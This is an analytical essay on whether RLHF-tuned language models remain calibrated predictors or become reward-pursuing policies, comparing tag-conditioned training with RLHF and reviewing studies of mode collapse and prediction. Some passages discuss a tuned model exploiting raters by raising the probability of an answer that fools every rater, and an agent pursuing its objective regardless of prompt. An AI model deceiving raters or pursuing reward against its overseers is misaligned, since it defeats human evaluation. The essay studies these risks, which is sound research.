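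Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first is 70% confident on every question. The second is 90% confident on 60 questions, of which it gets 54 right, and 40% confident on the other 40, of which it gets 16 right. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second has 0.15. The second model's lower score reflects a practical advantage, because users can tell from its confidence which answers to check. A comparison of tagging with RLHF would need both measures, since a method could reduce calibration error by making a model's confidence less informative.

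Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also distinguish token probabilities from the confidence a model states in words. They cite research in which stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models. This fits Christiano's argument that a tuned model should express its doubt by writing "probably". They add that most exams score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so training for high scores encourages confident guessing.

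### The missing test of a tagged model

None of the experiments described so far measured the calibration of a model prompted with a good tag, either to the truth or to held-out well-rated text. A direct test would need a fixed collection of answers written by many people, with several answers to each prompt and a rating for each answer. The experimenter would set some prompts aside and train a base model on the answers to the rest, without tags. A tag-conditioned model, trained on the same answers with their tags, and an RLHF-tuned model would both start from this base model. If the RLHF reward were the logarithm of an answer's chance of a good rating, with $\beta=1$, both methods would have the same ideal target. Any consistent difference in calibration would then come from the training, including errors in the reward model.

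To test calibration to the text, the experimenter would take the well-rated answers to the held-out prompts and pick one random position in each. At a temperature of 1, each model's confidence in its top token should match how often that token comes next. With 1,000 positions in a bin, an observed frequency of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a 5-point gap would be easy to detect. Several training runs per method would show how much of the gap was due to chance.

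Measuring calibration to the truth requires exam questions on which the tags record correctness. The experimenter should compute the tagged model's forecast in two ways. The first uses an option's probability after the good tag. The second uses both tags and takes the share of the option's total probability that falls under "good". The first forecast can be overconfident if the writers were guessing, as in the railway-station example. For each model, the experimenter would report the calibration error and the Brier score before and after fitting one temperature on separate questions. If the temperature removed most of the RLHF-tuned model's excess error, and the model still ranked the options in the same order as the starting model, RLHF had mainly sharpened the forecast.

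## Whether the tuned model still predicts or only acts

If RLHF only sharpened a model's forecasts, the tuned model would still be a predictor, and changing the temperature would recover its predictions. A stronger claim is that the model's probabilities are no longer forecasts after RLHF, while after conditional training they are still forecasts of highly rated text.

### The case for the contrast

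Two openings for a story may lead to slightly different scores. With a weak KL penalty, dropping the lower-scoring opening improves the RLHF objective, so RLHF tends to remove any variation that affects the reward. Dropping either opening does not lower the loss in conditional training, because that loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. This is a good reason to read a tagged model's outputs as ordinary probabilities.

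An RLHF-tuned model's outputs also add up to one, but we can split each of them into two factors:

$$\pi(x)=p(x)\,f(x).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a text $x$ before tuning, and $f$ is the factor by which tuning changed it. The KL penalty is $\beta$ times the average of $\log f$, so it limits how far tuning moves probability towards text with a higher reward. On this reading, $p$ describes a world made of text, and $f$ describes the choices the tuned model makes in it. A perfect tag-conditioned model also has such a factor, $P(\text{good}\mid x)/P(\text{good})$, but the data determines it.

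Conditioning on a "good" rating multiplies an answer's probability by at most $1/P(\text{good})$, which limits how far the model can exploit raters' mistakes. Suppose one answer in 10,000 fools every rater, and all the others have a 70% chance of a good rating. Conditioning raises the deceptive answer's probability from 0.01% to about 0.014%. The RLHF target, with the chance of a good rating as the reward and $\beta=0.03$, raises it to 69%.

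Conditioning has drawbacks too. Performance may suffer because learning a whole distribution is harder than finding a few good answers. A tagged model still exploits raters to some extent, and more so when the user asks for a more extreme score. Variety helps someone choosing among several drafts, but it is less useful for a system that acts in the physical world, where one good plan may be enough.

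The contrast also depends on how we describe the methods. Next-token training on human text is a form of behavioural cloning, which means learning to act by copying an expert, so we could call a base model a policy too. And text-davinci-002 lost variety even though OpenAI trained it by supervised fine-tuning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats supervised fine-tuning on the highest-rated model samples as essentially the same as a reinforcement learning update. If that is right, the important difference is between learning from a fixed body of text and learning from selected model outputs.

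### What mode collapse suggests

*Conditioning Predictive Models* uses the term "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the idea that RLHF produces a predictor of some conditioned part of the pretraining distribution. The alternative is that RLHF produces an agent that pursues high reward. The two could behave alike in training. Afterward, a developer could make a predictor safer by changing what it predicts, but an agent might keep pursuing its objective under any prompt.

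The paper describes the hypothesis as plausible but uncertain. It could fail, for example, if the model learns how to pursue goals in pretraining by predicting people who do. RLHF then trains the model to play only one helpful character, so it might preserve the ability to pursue goals and discard the rest of the model's predictive ability. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into RLHF, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, could counteract this by requiring the model to keep predicting other text.

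Mode collapse is indirect evidence against the hypothesis that the tuned model is still a conditioned predictor. An exact Bayesian update would preserve the odds between equally good answers. A collapsed model does not preserve them, so it differs systematically from a conditioned predictor in at least this respect and may differ in others.

The paper adds that collapse may be desirable for safety. Pretraining loss only weakly penalizes a model for giving some probability to text that no person would write. Those outputs are a risk if a developer wants to know what a careful human would say, and RLHF might remove them. This argument uses human approval as a proxy for how likely a human is to write something.

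In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on human answers and used each to score how much more typical a text was of human writers than of an ordinary tuned model. The scores identified human answers almost perfectly. But they agreed only weakly with raters' preferences on three datasets, and among answers of similar length the agreement fell to chance or reversed. Tuning a model for human approval can therefore remove strange text without making the model better at predicting what people write.

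### Predicting other people's text

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran the main test of whether tuned models still predict, in *Predicting vs. Acting*. They compared RLHF-tuned versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with their base models on nine text collections, including Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, recent news, instruction data and three sets of assistant chats. The tuned models had higher perplexity on all nine collections, even the chats, which resemble the text that RLHF trains a model to write.

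They then trained both kinds of model further on each collection. The tuned models still predicted worse than the base models, so their loss of predictive ability wasn't easy to reverse, though longer training might have reversed it.

Sharpening alone can't explain the result either. Li and colleagues also gave the models narrative passages with the last word missing and counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one, a count that doesn't depend on temperature.

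| Llama 2 model | Wrong tokens ranked higher, on average | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 7.62 | 68.4% |
| 7B, RLHF-tuned | 9.99 | 56.7% |
| 70B, base | 6.18 | 67.6% |
| 70B, RLHF-tuned | 8.64 | 66.5% |

The larger tuned model predicted the right word almost as often as its base model, but when it was wrong, it tended to rank the right word lower than the base model did.

The RLHF-tuned models' confidence also depended on whose text they were continuing. When they continued their own output, their top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models on both their own output and human text. On human text, the tuned models gave slightly more tokens a non-negligible probability than the base models did, whereas uniform sharpening would have reduced that number.

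To see how this confidence affects whole answers, Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They sampled only from the most likely tokens, those making up the top 90% of the probability for RLHF-tuned models and the top 70% for base models. These settings gave the two kinds of model similar scores on a standard measure of variety, the share of four-token sequences that are distinct. For the 70-billion-parameter models, this share was 44% after RLHF and 49% in the base model.

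On average, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the RLHF-tuned models' answers. About a quarter of the answers shared a 25-token sequence, about the length of a sentence. Nearly all 100 answers to a question about Python and JavaScript contained the same long phrases in the same order, with varied text in between. Li and colleagues call these phrases anchor spans.

### Whether acting requires self-prediction

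As an explanation, Li and colleagues propose that a system can't carry out a long task unless it can predict its own later steps. A prompt leaves many choices open, and one bad token can derail everything after it. If each token had a 0.1% chance of derailing a 500-token answer, about 39% of answers would go wrong. Keeping to familiar phrases would reduce that risk.

They support this with a result from reinforcement learning. An agent that can choose its next state freely does at least as well as one whose next state is partly random, because the best of several rewards is never below their average. A predictor can't remove the randomness, because other people's text is uncertain. They therefore expect some trade-off between predicting and acting in a model of fixed size, whatever the training method, and suggest pairing a model that acts with a separate one that predicts.

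This may explain why collapse is useful, but the evidence that tuned models plan around their own predictions is weaker. RLHF-tuned models had lower perplexity than base models on their own outputs. But at a temperature of 1, a model's average loss on its own samples is its entropy, so a model with less varied output always scores better at predicting itself. Li and colleagues found that the tuned model remained more confident even after they adjusted the sampling to equalize variety, but they measured variety by counting short sequences, which doesn't capture anchor spans.

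In another experiment, a linear predictor used a 7-billion-parameter model's internal activations to guess tokens up to three positions past the next one. It worked better for the RLHF-tuned model's text than for the base model's. This might reflect planning, but stock phrases are easy to complete without a plan. The base model's activations also predicted the tuned model's text better than the tuned model's activations predicted the base model's text, which suggests that the tuned model's text covers only part of the range of text the base model produces.

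The experiments compared base models with fully tuned ones, so they don't separate the effects of RLHF from those of the supervised training before it. They also included no tag-conditioned model. A perfect one would also have failed the perplexity test, because its probabilities are exactly right for well-rated text but the test includes other text too. In the earlier example with four answers, conditioning on "good" raises the loss 0.27 bits above the base model's when the test text is a random sample of all the answers.

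Yuan and colleagues demonstrated the same effect in trained models. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on human answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where users also voted on the answers. Some runs weighted all answers to a question equally, and others gave popular answers more weight. All runs used next-token likelihood rather than reinforcement learning. At the strongest weighting, the models predicted new human answers worse than the equally weighted models did in all four combinations of model and dataset. Prediction also worsened when unpopular answers got more weight, and in all 40 runs that assigned the weights at random. Worse prediction of general human text therefore does not prove that a model has become a policy.

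In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues first fitted models to the human answers and then applied DPO to pairs of answers from the same source. DPO made the models worse at predicting new human answers and made their own answers less like human ones. When applied directly to the original tuned models, DPO again made them worse at predicting human answers. But in three of four cases their own answers became more like human ones, so evaluating the same training by likelihood and by samples can lead to opposite conclusions.

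### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Worse predictions could also mean that the model has forgotten something. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a case where the model still had the knowledge. They told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. In 200 separate requests, it answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave the right percentages.

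Copying two percentages out of a prompt is easy, so the opinion surveys in the same work are a better test of prediction. The experimenters asked GPT-4o to answer 100 survey questions as people with various ages, incomes and other traits. They also asked it directly what share of Americans would choose each option. They measured the error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The error was 0.46 for the role-played answers and 0.22 for the direct estimates, so the model could predict the variety of opinion better than its sampled answers showed.

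This is some of the best evidence for treating a tuned model's token probabilities as choices. It also fits Christiano's argument that such a model should state its forecasts in words. But RLHF may not be the cause. Jang and colleagues tested how closely samples from each training stage of OLMo 2, an open model family, matched five stated distributions.

| Stage | Average distance from the stated distribution |
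|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 0.442 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about two fifths of the total increase, and DPO for slightly more. A version of Mistral 7B whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning also got worse, from 0.20 to 0.45. Extra training on code, without instructions, did not do similar damage to a Qwen model, so further training is not in itself the cause.

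A study of human decisions gives more support to the idea that tuning changes a model's predictions of what people will do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on about 10,000 decisions by people playing games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. They measured how well each model's probabilities for the available choices correlated with what people did.

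Base models won 213 of 235 valid comparisons against tuned models. Telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the tuned models, which lost 105 of 108 comparisons with that prompt. But tuned models won 57 of 71 comparisons on games played once and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In bargaining, tuned models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on.

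Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuned models predict that people will behave as they should. People often do in a single simple choice, but over several rounds they retaliate, return favours and react to bad offers, and base models predict this behaviour better. General forgetting doesn't explain the pattern well, because it would have made the tuned models worse everywhere. The comparisons use correlation, so the model that scores higher isn't necessarily calibrated. They also combine the effects of all the tuning stages.

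*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' knowledge of real-world population distributions and found that instruction-tuned models did as well as their base models or better overall in every family it compared. Both kinds did poorly, and tuning lowered scores on some individual tasks, but the result still counts against a blanket claim that tuned models can't predict.

### Why collapse doesn't imply a policy

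Low entropy doesn't distinguish a policy from a predictor. Given the first half of a famous speech, a good base model will assign a probability near 1 to each following word, because the text is that predictable. Similarly, a base model trained by next-token likelihood on the outputs of a collapsed chatbot would accurately predict the chatbot, and so its own outputs would be collapsed too.

High entropy doesn't show that a model is a predictor either. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest policy is to choose each move a third of the time. This policy has maximum entropy, but its probabilities aren't forecasts of anything. A strong KL penalty can also keep a policy varied. In the example with four answers, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 10 raises the entropy of the RLHF target from 0.99 to 1.83 bits, almost the base model's 1.85. At $\beta = 10$, the target gives answer C a probability of 19%, although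 C makes up only 8.6% of well-rated answers.

The same model can both predict and act. Suppose a tag-conditioned model forecasts the moves of winning chess players, and a program plays a move sampled from those forecasts. The program has a policy, but the model's probabilities are still forecasts of winning players' moves. If the program instead samples 100 moves and plays the one a separate evaluator scores highest, its moves will be much less varied than the model's forecasts.

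Any set of probabilities is a perfect forecast of some imaginary source with exactly those frequencies, so experimenters must choose a source before they can test whether a model predicts it. For a tag-conditioned model, the natural choice is new text with the same tag. For an RLHF-tuned model, it is the starting model's distribution conditioned on a good rating, which experimenters can approximate by sampling from the starting model and keeping the answers that raters approve.

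### Observations that would separate the readings

Once the source is chosen, an experimenter can compare the odds between two answers before and after tuning. If the tuned model predicts well-rated text, tuning should only multiply those odds by the ratio of the answers' chances of a good rating. A much larger change suggests that the model's probabilities depend on the reward in some other way. Unchanged odds between equally rated answers don't show that the model predicts, since the ideal RLHF policy also leaves those odds unchanged.

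Measuring loss on new, well-rated text also avoids the problem with general text. The table continues the example with four answers, treating each as a single token. The collapsed model assigns 97% probability to A and 1% to each of the others. The last column shows each model's loss after fitting its best temperature.

| Model | Odds of A to B | Loss in bits | Loss at best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
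| Perfect tag-conditioned model | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Base model | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.45 |
| RLHF target, $\beta=0.1$ | 1.33 | 1.99 | 1.43 |
| Collapsed model | 97 | 3.25 | 1.77 |

At a temperature of 1, the RLHF target predicts well-rated answers worse than the base model does. Adjusting the temperature makes it almost as good as the tagged model, because it still contains nearly all the information about which answers are common and well rated. The collapsed model remains worse than the base model, since no temperature can restore the differences between B, C and D. This measurement therefore detects collapse well but may not detect a policy that training has only sharpened.

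The bad tag allows a check that is possible only with conditional training. Under that tag, a predictor should produce badly rated texts as often as they occur among all badly rated texts, and averaging its probabilities under the two tags, weighted by how common each tag is, should give the frequencies in the whole collection. In the example, 70% of answers are good and 30% are bad. Answer A has a probability of 51.4% under the good tag and should have 13.3% under the bad one, which gives $0.7\times0.514+0.3\times0.133=0.40$, its frequency in the original text. If a model writes good text under the good tag but caricatures of bad text under the bad tag, it has learned to separate the categories without learning how often different texts occur within them.

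An RLHF-tuned model has no "bad" tag, but an experimenter could ask it to write a typical answer that raters would reject. If it failed, the reason would be unclear, because the model might be able to predict such an answer but refuse to write it. Asking for the percentages, as worked with GPT-4o, would help distinguish inability from refusal.

We can learn more from changing the evidence in the prompt than from any single probability. In the earlier example, 80% of the villages have a railway station. If the prompt adds independent facts that are each three times as common in villages without a station, each fact should divide the odds of "yes" by three. The table compares a calibrated predictor with a model that raises the same odds to the power of 2.5 and with one that always picks the likelier answer.

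| Evidence | Predictor | Sharpened model | Always picks the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 80% | 97% | 100% |
| One added fact | 57% | 67% | 100% |
| Two added facts | 31% | 12% | 0% |

The sharpened model responds to every fact, and a temperature of 2.5 would recover the predictor's figures. The last model doesn't change its answer after the first fact, then reverses it. When Jang and colleagues swapped the stated probabilities of A and B, GPT-4o likewise switched its answer from A to B and never produced a mixture of the two.

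Experimenters would need to run these tests on prompts unlike those used in tuning. A predictor and a reward-seeking agent could give the same probabilities on familiar prompts, where predicting well-rated answers and earning reward lead to the same output. The RLHF conditioning hypothesis is mainly about unfamiliar prompts, such as those where a typical well-rated writer would say one thing but the reward model would score another more highly.
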